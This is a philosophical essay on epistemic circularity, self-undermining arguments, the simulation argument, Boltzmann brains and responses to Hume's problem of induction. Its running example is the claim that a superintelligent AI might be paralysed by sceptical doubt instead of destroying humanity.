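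In a later work quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston conceded that we could say the same about gazing into a crystal ball: if it is reliable, then its record, as read in the crystal ball, will show that it is. This sort of argument does not help us separate good sources from bad ones, which is what we want to do when we ask whether to trust a source. Stewart Cohen formulated a stricter principle, that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. This does not exclude Roxanne's procedure, because she might come to know what the gauge shows and that it is reliable at the same time. To exclude it, we would have to add that she must know that the gauge is reliable first, and independently of the gauge.

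The critic can also point out that the forecaster is arguing in public. A person may be justified in a belief she cannot defend, and that may be enough for her own purposes. But someone who publishes reasons for thinking that AI will not destroy humanity is trying to convince other people, and they cannot use a justification that she cannot give them.

I think the critic's best point would be that the forecaster raised the doubt himself. A baker who has never heard of Hume can expect her bread to be nourishing without worrying about the problem of induction, but the forecaster does not have the excuse of ignorance. If a mechanic tells Roxanne that her gauge sticks, she has a reason to distrust it, and looking at the gauge again will not remove that reason. The critic says that the forecaster, by insisting that Hume's problem is unsolved, has in effect given himself the same kind of reason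 to distrust induction.

But Hume argued only that we lack a certain kind of argument for trusting induction, and that lack is not evidence that induction goes wrong. If the mechanic had said only that nobody can prove any gauge accurate without relying on some measurement, Roxanne would have had no new reason to distrust hers.

The point about arguing in public is weaker than it looks, because the audience still relies on induction. Alston held that an epistemically circular argument cannot persuade someone who rejects the relevant source of belief, such as sense perception, in practice as well as in theory. It can still help someone who goes on trusting her senses but is puzzled about whether she should. The paralysis forecast requires less of readers, who only have to follow an inductive inference, as they do all day. A reader who had given up induction in practice would have no reason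 to find the forecast convincing, but she would also have no reason to expect a superintelligent machine to be dangerous, so she would not need reassuring.

Roxanne's case is harder to dismiss, and it supports some kind of requirement. She could have checked by dipping a stick in the tank, just as we can check a crystal ball by waiting to see whether its predictions come true. It is reasonable to ask for an independent check when one is available and a good deal depends on the answer. But no independent check is available for induction as a whole, since any check that told us about future cases would use induction again.

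If we insist on a check anyway, we run into what ancient sceptics called the problem of the criterion. Suppose we can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable. Suppose also that we can know a source is reliable only if we first know that some of its beliefs are true. We might use a second source to check the first, but then we would need to know that the second was reliable. Because we have only finitely many sources, we would eventually have to rely on one we had not checked, so if both suppositions are right, nobody knows anything.

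Alston reaches a similar result by imagining someone who wants to show that she is justified in trusting her senses and to defend every premise she uses. She cites the record of true perceptual beliefs. To justify accepting each item in the record, she cites the principle that beliefs based on how things appear are justified unless there is a reason against them. But on Alston's view, which he admits is controversial, that principle can be true only if perception is reliable. To defend it, she has to use the claim that she is justified in believing perception reliable. Her argument is then circular in the simplest way, because that claim is what she set out to show.

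He calls what she was looking for "full reflective justification" and argues that no belief can have it. In his image, we can tie down any belief as securely as we like, but we cannot also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that one, and so on. He does not think this should worry us much, because our beliefs lack justification only if justification requires us to defend every principle we rely on, and he finds no good reason to accept that requirement.

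Not everyone is persuaded by Alston. Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, remarks on the surprising number of philosophers who defend some kinds of circular argument, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution to the problem is completely satisfactory. But doubts about Alston are not enough for the critic of the paralysis forecast, who needs a requirement that this forecast fails and other forecasts pass. The demand for an answer to the sceptic is not such a requirement, because forecasts of rain fail it too. So does the charge of hypocrisy, since the critic relied on perception to read the forecaster's words and on memory to recall step 1 when he reached step 5.

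Because the critic relies on memory, he cannot use the demand to single out the paralysis forecast as especially bad. His reliance on memory does not prove that the demand is mistaken, and this argument would be another *tu quoque* if it were meant to prove that.

Worley (2018) takes a stricter view than Alston in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, which discusses how to give an artificial general intelligence goals that suit human interests. Citing Alston's paper, he describes epistemic circularity as the problem that nothing can be reliably known without first knowing something reliably. That is close to the demand that leads to the problem of the criterion, whereas Alston concluded that epistemic circularity "places no limits whatsoever" on what we can know. Worley does not infer that research should stop, but recommends choosing a small number of assumptions and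 reasoning as if we knew them to be true.

### Arguing from premises one does not hold

If people may reason from assumptions they cannot defend, perhaps the forecaster can avoid the charge by not endorsing induction at all. We often argue from premises we do not believe. In a *reductio ad absurdum*, someone assumes a claim in order to refute it. To prove that there is no largest whole number, for example, she supposes that there is one and adds 1 to it. The result is a larger whole number, which contradicts the supposition, so she rejects the supposition. It would be silly to call her a hypocrite for assuming something she thinks is false.

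The ancient sceptics often argued from their opponents' premises in this way, but they did not always want to reach a conclusion of their own. Sextus Empiricus presented arguments that there is no such thing as proof. Critics replied that if he had proved this, there was at least one proof, and if he had not, nobody needed to believe him. Sextus compared his argument to a purgative drug, which leaves the body along with the fluids it drives out. He also compared the sceptic to a person who climbs a ladder to a high place and then kicks it over. In the Dialogues, Philo similarly reports the sceptics' view that reason, considered in the abstract, "furnishes invincible arguments against itself".

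The paralysis argument is hard to put in the form of a reductio. We would have to assume that induction is trustworthy and derive a contradiction, but "a superintelligent machine may freeze" does not contradict that assumption. A machine might freeze even though induction is trustworthy, because it had set itself an impossible standard.

Sextus compared his argument to a ladder that can be kicked away after climbing, but a forecaster can't use this reply either. Sextus wanted to stop believing things, so he no longer needed the argument once his reader had stopped too. The forecaster wants us to keep thinking that the machine may freeze. If he rejects the inductive inferences that led him to that conclusion, he no longer has any reason to expect paralysis rather than destruction.

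A more modest version of the argument does work, because it starts from what its audience already accepts. People who fear that a superintelligent AI will destroy humanity trust experience enough to predict that such a machine would be capable and would pursue its goals. The forecaster can argue that, by the same standard, they should give some weight to the possibility that it would get stuck on sceptical problems. If they accept his other premises, they should then be less confident of disaster, whatever he thinks about induction.

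Corabi wants to offer reasons for optimism. If he relies on his opponents' trust in experience only for the sake of argument, he shows that people who trust experience should worry less, but he gives himself no reason for optimism unless he trusts it too. It is simpler for him to admit that he trusts induction, and he has no reason not to unless the critic can establish that he must answer the sceptic.

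He could also follow Worley and openly adopt induction as an assumption. Worley chooses assumptions by asking what would happen if they were wrong. He argues that wrongly believing in a plan for making AI safe could be vastly worse than wrongly rejecting one that would have worked, so researchers should prefer assumptions that make the first mistake less likely. We cannot use this rule to decide whether to assume induction, because estimating how bad any mistake would be means relying on past experience. Once we have assumed induction, the rule gives us a reason to be careful about relying on paralysis for safety, since being wrong could be disastrous.

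### A conclusion that attacks its own evidence

The critic has one more way to defend step 3, which does not depend on what the forecaster can say to a sceptic. An argument is self-undermining if its conclusion, if true, gives us reason to distrust the evidence for it. Suppose a historian reads in an archived letter that a forger wrote every letter in the archive. If she concludes from this letter alone that they are all forgeries, she has to count it as a forgery too, and she loses her reason for the conclusion.

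This is different from circularity. Roxanne's conclusion that her gauge is reliable would, if true, make her evidence look better, but she had to trust the gauge to reach it. The historian's conclusion makes her own evidence look worse. She can't repair the argument by saying that everyone has to trust something, because the letter gives her a particular reason not to trust it.

Whether an argument undermines itself can depend on the scope of its conclusion. Ćirković and Walker claim that induction will become less useful. This is itself a prediction about the distant future, so the claim may give us some reason to be less confident in it. But they distinguish their position from Hume's, and they can consistently say that induction works well enough now for us to predict that it will work less well later.

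The paralysis forecast undermines itself only if the truth of its conclusion would give us reason to doubt induction. The bare claim that a machine may stop acting does not seem to do that. But the critic can add that the machine would stop because it had reasoned better than we do. If a mind far more rational than ours would find no reason to trust experience, we would have some reason to think that we are wrong to trust it too, and the forecast depends on that trust.

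## Arguments whose conclusions undermine their own evidence

Philosophers and physicists have taken seriously at least two arguments that may make the same mistake as the imaginary historian who infers from one forged letter that every letter is forged. The conclusion of one is that we may be living in a computer simulation. The conclusion of the other is that each of us may be a brain that came together by chance and will fall apart in a moment. Both arguments start from ordinary science and end by casting doubt on it, so they are useful to compare with the paralysis forecast.

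### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published his simulation argument in 2003. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says it shows that at least one of three claims is true: human beings will very probably die out before they reach a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

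Bostrom's simulation argument depends on evidence about computers. He uses physics to estimate what computers a technologically mature civilisation could build, and concludes that it could run a huge number of simulations of people with experiences like ours, using a tiny fraction of its resources. If a substantial share of such civilisations did this, simulated people would far outnumber people who aren't simulated.

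Bostrom uses an analogy to get from these numbers to a conclusion about ourselves, which Birch (2012) sets out in detail in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*. Suppose 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no observable effect, and a man knows nothing else that bears on whether he carries it. His credence (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that he does should be 0.6. Bostrom thinks that, in the same way, if we learned what fraction of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, that fraction should be our credence that we do. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that nearly all civilisations either die out early or have no interest in such simulations. That leaves 0.3 for a world in which almost everyone like her is simulated, so her credence that she is simulated should be at least about 0.3.

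Physicists worked out the limits of computing by studying the world around them. If that world is a simulation, they were studying something a programmer made up, and the computers outside it may obey different laws. The conclusion therefore seems to take away the reason for believing the premise about computing power.

Bostrom replies that one of the three claims is true whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, the outside world evidently permits simulations, and the third claim is true. If we are not, the evidence about computing is what it appears to be, and the original reasoning holds.

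This may save the three-way conclusion, but it gives nobody a reason to think they are simulated. If Bostrom supposes that we are not in a simulation, sound physics can support only early extinction or lack of interest, because the remaining claim is then false. If he supposes that we are in one, he has assumed that claim without giving evidence for it. The alarming part of the argument was the credence of 0.3, which still depends on trusting the physics.

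### Birch's complaint of selective scepticism

Birch identifies three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that we can learn about the physical limits of computation from scientific evidence, which Bostrom needs in order to count the simulated people. The second, which Bostrom also needs, is that we cannot learn from our evidence anything that would settle whether we are simulated, such as whether we have real human hands. If we could, we should consult that evidence, just as a man wondering whether he has a DNA sequence that causes red hair should look in a mirror. The third claim, which is very plausible, is that we know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation.

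Bostrom therefore has to deny that we know about our own bodies as well as we know about physics. Birch calls this combination of "scientific realism and limb scepticism" selective scepticism. Cleanthes also complained about selective doubt, but he accused his opponents of prejudice, whereas Birch argues that the simulation argument requires its defender to doubt selectively.

A defender could say that even simulated people learn something about the real computers. If they can see a powerful computer in their own world, the machine running the simulation must be at least as powerful. Birch answers that the simulators could just give one observer the experience of reading about a powerful computer, which would take much less computing power than building a working virtual one. A simulated person could safely infer only that some civilisation was able to run at least one simulation.

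Bostrom could also retreat to the claim that the physics is right if we are not simulated. Birch tests this by changing the DNA case so that the man still hears that 60% of people carry the sequence, but knows that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. If he has some reason to think he is not a carrier, he can believe the figure, but that reason is also evidence about his own case, so he should not simply set his probability of being a carrier at 0.6. Without such a reason, he cannot rely on the figure at all.

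Birch allows one exception, from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose a brain in a vat has experiences that match yours in every detail. You might then doubt whether you are the person or the brain but keep your beliefs about the world, because the world is the same either way and the person's experiences of it are accurate. But if you learned that bananas look a different colour to the brain, you could no longer trust your belief about the colour of bananas. For Bostrom's argument to fit the exception, simulated people would have to be as well informed about the physics of computing as real people, and Birch sees no reason to expect this.

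Birch may be too pessimistic here. Bostrom considers civilisations that simulate their own history, and someone studying her ancestors would have a reason to give them the right physics. But she might also simplify the physics to save computing power, or change it to see what would happen. So how far the conclusion undermines the evidence depends on how accurately simulators tend to reproduce their own physics.

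### Comparing worlds before looking at the evidence

A defender can rebuild the argument so that it relies less on the disputed physics. Suppose a woman thinks her descendants will run a thousand simulations of the early twenty-first century. She also thinks the contents of private kitchens will be lost to history, and therefore that nobody in the simulations will own her chipped blue mug with a picture of Leeds Town Hall. She looks at the mug and concludes that she is on the original Earth, because she believes the mug exists only there.

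This is too easy, because she put the mug on the original Earth when she drew up the picture. She could have drawn the same layout, an original and a thousand simulations, with the mug in simulation 412. A mug is no more likely to be in one place than another. If she gives all 1,001 placements the same probability before looking, seeing the mug leaves them equal, so her credence that she is on the original Earth should be 1/1,001, given that layout.

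The rebuilt argument meets part of Birch's complaint. It gives her a reason to keep believing in the general layout while doubting her own position in it, because it would be odd to be confident in advance that the owner of this particular mug is not simulated. She only has to give worlds with this layout some probability before she considers any evidence. She does not have to assume that physicists in her world have discovered the laws of the world outside.

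But the result now depends heavily on those initial probabilities, and it is hard to say which worlds deserve equal ones, because almost any two worlds are alike under some description. Large numbers also cause trouble. Suppose every physicist agreed that simulating a person is impossible. She could still imagine an outside civilisation that runs 10²⁰ simulations of people whose physicists all agree on this. Unless she gives that world an extremely small initial probability, the number of people in it may lead her to conclude that she is one of them. Evidence about computing, which made Bostrom's argument more interesting than the brain in a vat, would then make no difference.

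### Boltzmann brains

*Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) contains an argument structured like Bostrom's but with a conflicting conclusion, that the reader is a "freak observer" who formed spontaneously in a random fluctuation. Physicists call such observers Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that the whole visible world might be a chance fluctuation in a universe otherwise in equilibrium. His suggestion has a problem, because small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, and a single brain with false memories of a galaxy needs a far smaller fluctuation than a galaxy does.

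*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll 2017) gives two conditions for the problem to arise. The universe must undergo random fluctuations that could produce conscious observers, known as Boltzmann brains, and it must last much longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁶ years. The leading model of the universe arguably meets both conditions, though Carroll thinks that some ways of understanding quantum mechanics avoid the fluctuations. If the universe does meet both, Boltzmann brains will eventually outnumber ordinary observers by an enormous margin, and most observers with exactly our experiences and apparent memories will be random fluctuations.

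In a universe dominated by fluctuations, nearly everyone who seems to remember looking twice at the radiation left over from the Big Bang is a fluctuation, and the memory is part of it. This weakens the reply that we can see we are not fluctuations. According to that reply, we have arms and legs, and astronomers still detect the radiation when they look again, whereas a fluke should have disappeared.

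Carroll concludes that we have no evidence against being random fluctuations. He objects to theories that predict we are because they are "cognitively unstable", meaning that no one can consistently believe both that such a theory is true and that they have good grounds for it. Someone who accepts the theory because of her knowledge of physics has to conclude that this knowledge probably came into her head by chance, which leaves her no reason to accept the theory.

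He recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it, which means ruling them out before considering any data. He admits that this does not show them to be false. *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out that instability would be a useful way to exclude cosmological models that agree with every observation. But its usefulness should also make us a little suspicious, because we would be learning about the distant future of the universe by considering what we would like to be able to trust.

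Elga (2024) turns this suspicion into an objection in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*. Carroll's reason for ruling out universes full of Boltzmann brains seems to apply equally to worlds full of other badly misled creatures, such as people in deceptive simulations. Suppose engineers one day try to build a device that will create vast numbers of these creatures if, and only if, someone starts a nuclear war. If we are entitled to be nearly certain that the creatures will never exist, we should expect either that every attempt to build the device will mysteriously fail or that nobody will ever start a nuclear war. But it would be absurd to think we could prevent wars this way.

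If Carroll ruled out every world in which such creatures might come to exist, whether or not they do, he would exclude many worlds in which nobody is deceived, for no good reason. Elga describes this objection as far from decisive, but it does suggest that the mistake is in reasoning from the theory to the belief that one is a Boltzmann brain, and that a rule about which universes can exist is the wrong way to fix it.

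### A test for self-undermining arguments

We can describe the fault more precisely with probabilities. Let R be the claim that the records someone relies on are reliable, and let C be the conclusion she draws from them. The question to ask is whether C, if true, would make R less probable. Bayes's theorem gives

P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / P(R) ≤ P(R | C) / P(R)

The left-hand side is the probability of the conclusion given that the records are reliable. The inequality holds because P(C) cannot be greater than 1.

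Suppose she is 99% confident that her records are reliable, but they would have only a 1% chance of being reliable if the conclusion were true. Then P(C | R), the probability of the conclusion given that the records are reliable, is at most 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. So she cannot both trust the records and find that they make the conclusion likely.

This limit is generous, as we can see by counting cases. Out of 10,000 cases, the records are unreliable in 100. The conclusion brings unreliable records with it 99% of the time, so it can be true in at most about 101 cases, or there would not be enough unreliable records to go round. In only one of those 101 cases are the records reliable. So if she takes her records to be reliable, she should give the conclusion a probability of at most about one in 9,900. The same counting gives a limit on her overall credence in the conclusion:

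P(C) ≤ (1 − P(R)) / (1 − P(R | C))

If C is the hypothesis that she is a Boltzmann brain, P(R | C) is practically zero, because she would have acquired her memories of physics by chance. Her credence that she is one therefore cannot be greater than her credence that her records are unreliable. Carroll's proposal goes further than the formula by recommending that she keep trusting her records. The formula also allows her to stop trusting them, but then she would need some other reason to believe in Boltzmann brains.

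The simulation argument is less clear-cut. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that she is simulated and is 99% confident in what she has read about computing in the unsimulated world. She then has to think that simulators tell the truth about computing at least 97% of the time. If she were only 80% confident, they would have to tell the truth only a third of the time. Birch's complaint then becomes one of degree, because a defender who relies more firmly on the physics has to suppose that the simulators are more honest.

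### When evidence of unreliability comes from an unreliable source

The test has an important limit, because something can be evidence for a conclusion even if we do not trust its content. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, gives the example of a woman who swallows a pill from a bottle she believes contains aspirin. She then reads on the label that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the real text on pill bottles.

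If she has not taken the drug, she can trust her reading of the label, which implies that she has taken it. If she has taken it, she can't trust that reading, which was her evidence for having taken it. Neither belief seems stable. But suppose she was certain beforehand that the bottle was correctly labelled, that no other hallucinogen was around, and that she reads accurately when sober. If the bottle had contained aspirin, she would have seen the word "aspirin". She could see "Labelscramble" only if she had taken it, so she can be certain that she has.

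In this version she treats the appearance of the label as a symptom, much as a doctor might diagnose a fever from what a delirious patient says, so she can learn from the label without believing it. The test is still right that the probability that she took the drug, given that she can read labels reliably, is nearly zero. But she can now reach the conclusion without relying on her ability to read labels.

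Elga then makes the case more realistic by adding other explanations. Perhaps someone mislabelled the bottle, or her eyesight is failing, or she took a different hallucinogen. If there were fifty such explanations, all equally likely beforehand and equally likely to produce this label, each would end up with a probability of about 2%. She should be confident that something is wrong, but not confident in any particular explanation.

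The details can also make it less likely that she took the drug. Suppose Labelscramble makes people see a hundred random characters, whereas a mislabelled bottle always carries the name and description of some real drug. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of that length, and almost all are gibberish. A readable label would then be very strong evidence that she had not taken Labelscramble and somebody had mixed up the bottles.

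Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, uses similar reasoning about cosmology. Boltzmann brains should mostly have disordered experiences, since there are far more possible disordered experiences than orderly ones. Suppose there are a million possible disordered observations for every orderly one, and Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. An orderly observation like ours is then about a million times as probable in a universe without Boltzmann brains as in a universe full of them. A theory that predicts a universe full of them would have to start out more than a million times as probable as its rival to remain more probable after we take our observation into account. Page thinks this deals with the problem and makes Carroll's special rule unnecessary.

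However, Page measures how well a theory predicts our observations by the share of all observations that are like ours, and Carroll gives a reason to distrust that method. Suppose biologists put the chance of intelligent life in Jupiter's atmosphere at one half, and calculate that if there are any Jovians, there are a trillion. Most intelligent beings in the solar system would then be Jovians, so by this method the fact that we are human reduces the chance that Jovians exist to less than 1%. It seems wrong that we could learn this without sending a probe.

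### Bracketing

Elga (2024) proposes a general rule for evidence that casts doubt on its own source. He illustrates it with two routes to a city called Shangri-La. Everyone who arrives by route A has her memory of the route replaced with a false memory of route B. A traveller who knows this tosses a fair coin to choose her route, and takes route B. Just before she enters the city, she is certain which way she came. Once inside, she would have the same memory whichever way she had come, so her credence that she took route B should drop to one half. She can still trust her memory of the song she sang on the way, because nobody tampers with that.

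Elga suggests that she bracket the suspect memory. She should set aside her trust in it, work out what she would believe without that trust, and then take into account only the fact that she has the memory. For instance, if only 30% of the people who took route A had their memories altered, having a memory of route B would be some evidence that she took route B. Her credence that she did should then be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.77. We do much the same with a known liar when we stop believing what he tells us but still try to work out why he said it.

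The rule works well when the doubt is limited to one memory or to pill labels. With Boltzmann brains, we would have to set aside nearly everything we remember and all of our science. Elga asks what his rule implies then and answers, "I have no idea, and maybe nothing". Someone who sets aside almost all of her beliefs may well have no definite credences left.

The rule may give an unwelcome answer, if it gives one at all. A woman who brackets everything might avoid concluding that she is a Boltzmann brain but become confident that something has gone badly wrong. She might be in a vat or a simulation, or modern cosmology might be entirely mistaken. Elga finds this almost as hard to accept as the conclusion that she is a Boltzmann brain.

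Sinan Dogramaci argues that a belief that we are Boltzmann brains would depend entirely on ordinary science, so it can't give us a reason to abandon that science. He thinks we can go on believing that we are human even if the universe is full of Boltzmann brains. Elga accepts that we should not be confident that we are Boltzmann brains, but says it doesn't follow that we can go on believing we are human, because we might instead have to suspect that something else is wrong.

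Pittard develops a similar worry in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*. He agrees that a requirement to believe that one is a Boltzmann brain would be incoherent, since the only grounds for the belief are reports from human scientists, about whom a Boltzmann brain knows nothing. But he argues that if our best science appears to support a theory that would discredit that science, we have some reason to think we are mistaken about what the scientific evidence is. Avni (2022) is more willing to accept the original conclusion, and argues that it may be rational for someone to believe that her brain is probably a Boltzmann brain.

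Elga is more optimistic in his later paper than in his earlier one. He compares the hypothesis that we are ordinary people in a small universe with the hypothesis that we are Boltzmann brains in a large one, and concludes that the threat of instability is an illusion. That would remove the puzzle about having no stable belief to settle on, but it would not allow anyone to rely on cosmology as a source of knowledge while concluding from it that she is a Boltzmann brain.

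### Applying the test to the paralysis forecast

For the paralysis forecast, let C be the claim that a superintelligent machine would freeze because it could not answer the sceptic, and let R be the claim that our records of human beings and computers are reliable. If such a machine froze, psychologists would have no reason to discard their studies of how people make decisions, and engineers would have no reason to doubt that computers carry out their programs. C concerns the psychology of one kind of machine, so P(R | C) is very close to P(R). When the two are equal, the test places no limit on how probable C can be.

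The forecaster can be consistent even if they are not quite equal. Suppose he is 99% confident in his records and thinks there is a one-in-eight chance of paralysis. His credences are consistent as long as he would still be at least 92% confident in the records after learning that the machine had frozen. It is hard to see why the news should lower his confidence even that much.

Some other forecasts about AI would fail this test. For example, someone might argue, entirely from published scientific data, that a hidden superintelligent machine has already falsified nearly all published scientific data. If he is right, his data are probably false, and he is in the same position as the historian. Corabi's argument does not undermine its own evidence in this way. Passing the test does not make the forecast probable, since the evidence for it may be thin for ordinary reasons.

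But R leaves out the critic's other point, that the machine might stop because it had reasoned better than we do. The critic has a completely general doubt in mind. An AI might also stop for a narrower reason, such as suspecting that its own surroundings are simulated, but that suspicion need not cast doubt on ours.

To take account of this, we can replace R with J, the claim that we are justified in relying on experience. The reason the machine freezes now matters. If it would freeze only when its doubts were sound, then C implies that J is false. The forecast could then be no more probable than the claim that the sceptic is right, and anyone who took experience to be a source of justified belief would have to give the forecast no credence. The critic is therefore right that this version of the forecast undermines itself.

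But the machine might freeze because its designers had made it demand proof before acting, or because it had mistaken the lack of an answer for a reason to stop. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of paralysis at one in eight, and the chance that the machine's doubts were sound, if it did freeze, at one in five. He then has to give a probability of at least 2.5% to the claim that we are not justified in relying on experience. Someone who describes Hume's problem as unsolved can accept that and still be confident enough in experience to make forecasts.

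This is a problem for Corabi's argument, which gets much of its appeal from the idea that a more rational mind would lack the quirks that let people act despite their doubts. The more the forecaster attributes the machine's paralysis to superior rationality, the more reason we have to share its doubts. If he attributes the paralysis to a flaw, he avoids that problem but has to explain why something so intelligent would have the flaw and keep it. He could avoid the choice if people were entitled to carry on without answering the sceptic and the machine, for some reason, was not.

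## How investigation goes on without an answer to the sceptic

Few investigators have waited for a solution to Hume's problem of induction. Geologists have dated rocks and doctors have compared treatments without one. The reply from practice holds that they were right, because inquiry has never needed to answer the sceptic first. If so, the charge of hypocrisy fails at step 3, the claim that anyone who calls the problem unsolved may not use induction.

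Defenders of this reply mean different things by "properly", though. Some argue that people cannot help relying on experience, others that relying on it is reasonable as it stands, and others that it is the best option we have even if we have no reason to expect it to work. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A passenger over the Atlantic cannot leave the plane, whether or not it was sensible to board. A walker lost in a forest may do best to follow a stream downhill even if she has no idea whether it leads to a village.

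### Carrying on because nobody can stop

Sextus Empiricus, the Pyrrhonist who said that sceptics live by appearances, argued against induction about fifteen centuries before Hume. He said that someone who generalises from some cases may have missed an exception, and that she cannot check every case because there are infinitely many. Yet he let smoke remind him of fire and a scar remind him of a wound, because people had seen these pairs together before. He objected only to signs that philosophers take to reveal what nobody could observe, such as bodily movements as signs of a soul.

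A Pyrrhonist can leave a smoky building and say that it appears to be on fire without claiming to know that it is. Relying on appearances is enough for familiar things that regularly occur together, such as smoke and fire. It gives much less support to a forecast about superintelligent machines, because nobody has ever observed one.

Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, graded impressions by how persuasive they are and how well they survive checking. In his example, a man enters a dark room, sees a coil on the floor and takes it for a snake. He jumps over it, looks back and finds that it has not moved, which suggests a rope. But snakes are sluggish in winter, so he prods it with a stick to make sure. Carneades thought people should check more thoroughly when more is at stake, which is good advice for anyone predicting what a powerful AI system will do. Still, each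 check relies on how snakes and ropes have behaved before, so Hume's doubt about induction applies to the checks too. The advice is also optional, since the man could have left without prodding the coil.

Hume thought that inductive beliefs are unavoidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared expecting heat from a flame to feeling love for someone who treats us kindly, and held that reasoning can neither produce nor prevent the expectation. He suspected that instinct makes fewer mistakes here than slow, fallible reasoning would. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that he cured his sceptical gloom by dining, playing backgammon and talking with friends. After three or four hours of this, his speculations seemed so cold and ridiculous that he could not bring himself to continue them.

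But people also find it hard to give up bad habits of thought. Gerhard Schurz objects in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) that prejudice and superstition also rest on psychological habit, so Hume's account seems to put them on a level with science. Hume gave rules for judging causes, and someone who follows them will reject many superstitions. But those rules are based on what has worked in experience, so only people who already trust experience can use them to tell which habits are better.

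The appeal to necessity also doesn't cover every prediction a forecaster makes. We can't help expecting bread to nourish us, but we can decline to predict what a superintelligent machine will do. Hume advised philosophers to keep to subjects close to common life, where, as Philo points out in the *Dialogues*, they can check their reasoning against experience.

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who worked as a scientist for decades, denied that the sceptic's doubts are real. He thought real doubt begins when something surprising upsets a habit, as when a cook finds that her oven has burnt two loaves in a row. The doubt makes her uneasy, and she investigates until she has a belief she can act on. Writing "I doubt that fires are hot" on paper causes no such unease and prompts no investigation. Peirce concluded that inquiry has to start from the beliefs people actually have, though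 a later surprise may overturn any of them.

The cook has a local doubt, which rests on a particular reason to distrust one inference, from the setting on the dial to the heat inside the oven. Hume's global doubt applies to every inference of that kind, and nothing that happens in a kitchen will prompt or remove it. Scientists mostly do as Peirce recommends, attending to local doubts and ignoring global ones. The sceptic can answer that he was asking whether our beliefs have any justification, and that how sure we feel is irrelevant, because people can be free of doubt about something they have no good reason to believe.

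Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and social scientist, compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, and they never reach a dry dock where they could start again from the keel. W. V. Quine adopted the image and added that sceptical doubts themselves come from science. For example, we learned that the senses can deceive us when we found that a stick that looks bent in water feels straight, and that discovery relies on the senses. Quine thought that scientists could therefore use science to reply to these doubts. For instance, they can explain why people tend to notice useful similarities by pointing out that creatures that generalise badly tend to die before they reproduce.

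The sceptic may protest that he is borrowing scientific claims only to show that they lead to absurd conclusions, as in a *reductio ad absurdum*. Quine granted that this would be a fair argument if anyone could complete it. He remarked of induction that "the Humean predicament is the human predicament", and he had no more to offer on it than Hume did.

Neurath's ship allows the paralysis forecaster to use psychology and computer science to predict how a machine would respond to sceptical doubt, because those are the planks he has. But the image doesn't show that the ship is sound, since a crew whose timber was all rotten could keep replacing one bad plank with another.

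Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, defends a similar view in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He first concedes that the mathematics of probability does not solve Hume's problem. Suppose someone draws three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If she began by thinking that every proportion of red was equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she was certain that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, and she does not put any back, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red. Drawing a white ball makes red less likely on the first assumption and more likely on the second. Yudkowsky also imagines minds that expect an event less the more often it has happened. When asked why they keep reasoning this way although it has always failed, they cite those failures as a reason to expect it to work next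 time.

His response is to keep questioning his methods while using them. He asks how well his brain has worked, on which problems, and whether natural selection was likely to produce a brain that could find things out. He finds specific reasons to distrust it, since human brains evolved on the savannah and not for mathematics, but also reasons to trust it. He is willing to question every assumption, but he can only do so with the mind he has now. Handing the job to a computer program would not change that, because he would have to decide to trust the program.

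Yudkowsky admits that these justifications are circular. He contrasts them with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If believing the sheet were a way to learn about helium, people could do chemistry without observing anything, and nothing we know about how minds get information makes that plausible. We can give a much better account of how a brain that evolved among real objects might come to be right about them.

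The backward minds are a problem if this is taken as a reply to Hume, because they can examine their method by their own standards and approve of it. Schurz, following Wesley Salmon, sets out the two arguments side by side. Induction has succeeded, so by induction it will succeed. Counter-induction, which predicts the opposite of what has happened so far, has failed, so by counter-induction it will succeed. Both arguments start from true premises and have the same structure. Yudkowsky relies on common sense to tell good loops from bad ones, and says he is not trying to convince an ideal philosopher with an empty mind. His reply does require people who already reason inductively to change a method if their records show that it has done badly.

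### Carrying on because it is reasonable

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that we can ask for reasons only while taking something else for granted. A historian who looks up the date of a battle assumes that the earth existed long before she was born. If she doubted that, she couldn't use an archive to settle the date, because she would have to doubt the archive too. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to hinges, which have to stay put if a door is to turn.

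Crispin Wright developed this into a theory of entitlement, meaning a right to hold certain propositions without first arguing for them. These include the Uniformity Principle, the premise that Hume could not find an argument for. If Wright is correct, a forecaster can use induction and admit to having no argument for it without being a hypocrite.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Salmon's complaint that postulates of this sort make scientific method "a matter of faith". It is also unclear how to choose them. Bertrand Russell listed five postulates behind inductive reasoning, whereas Arthur Burks thought there might be several sets, each suited to a different inductive method. An astrologer could propose another set. A defender of hinges can answer that historians, chemists and astrologers all need the past to be real, but nobody needs to assume that the planets govern human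 affairs in order to investigate whether they do. This answer is fairly good, but it also means that nobody can treat "this AI system will behave in use as it did in tests" as a hinge, because engineers can investigate whether it will.

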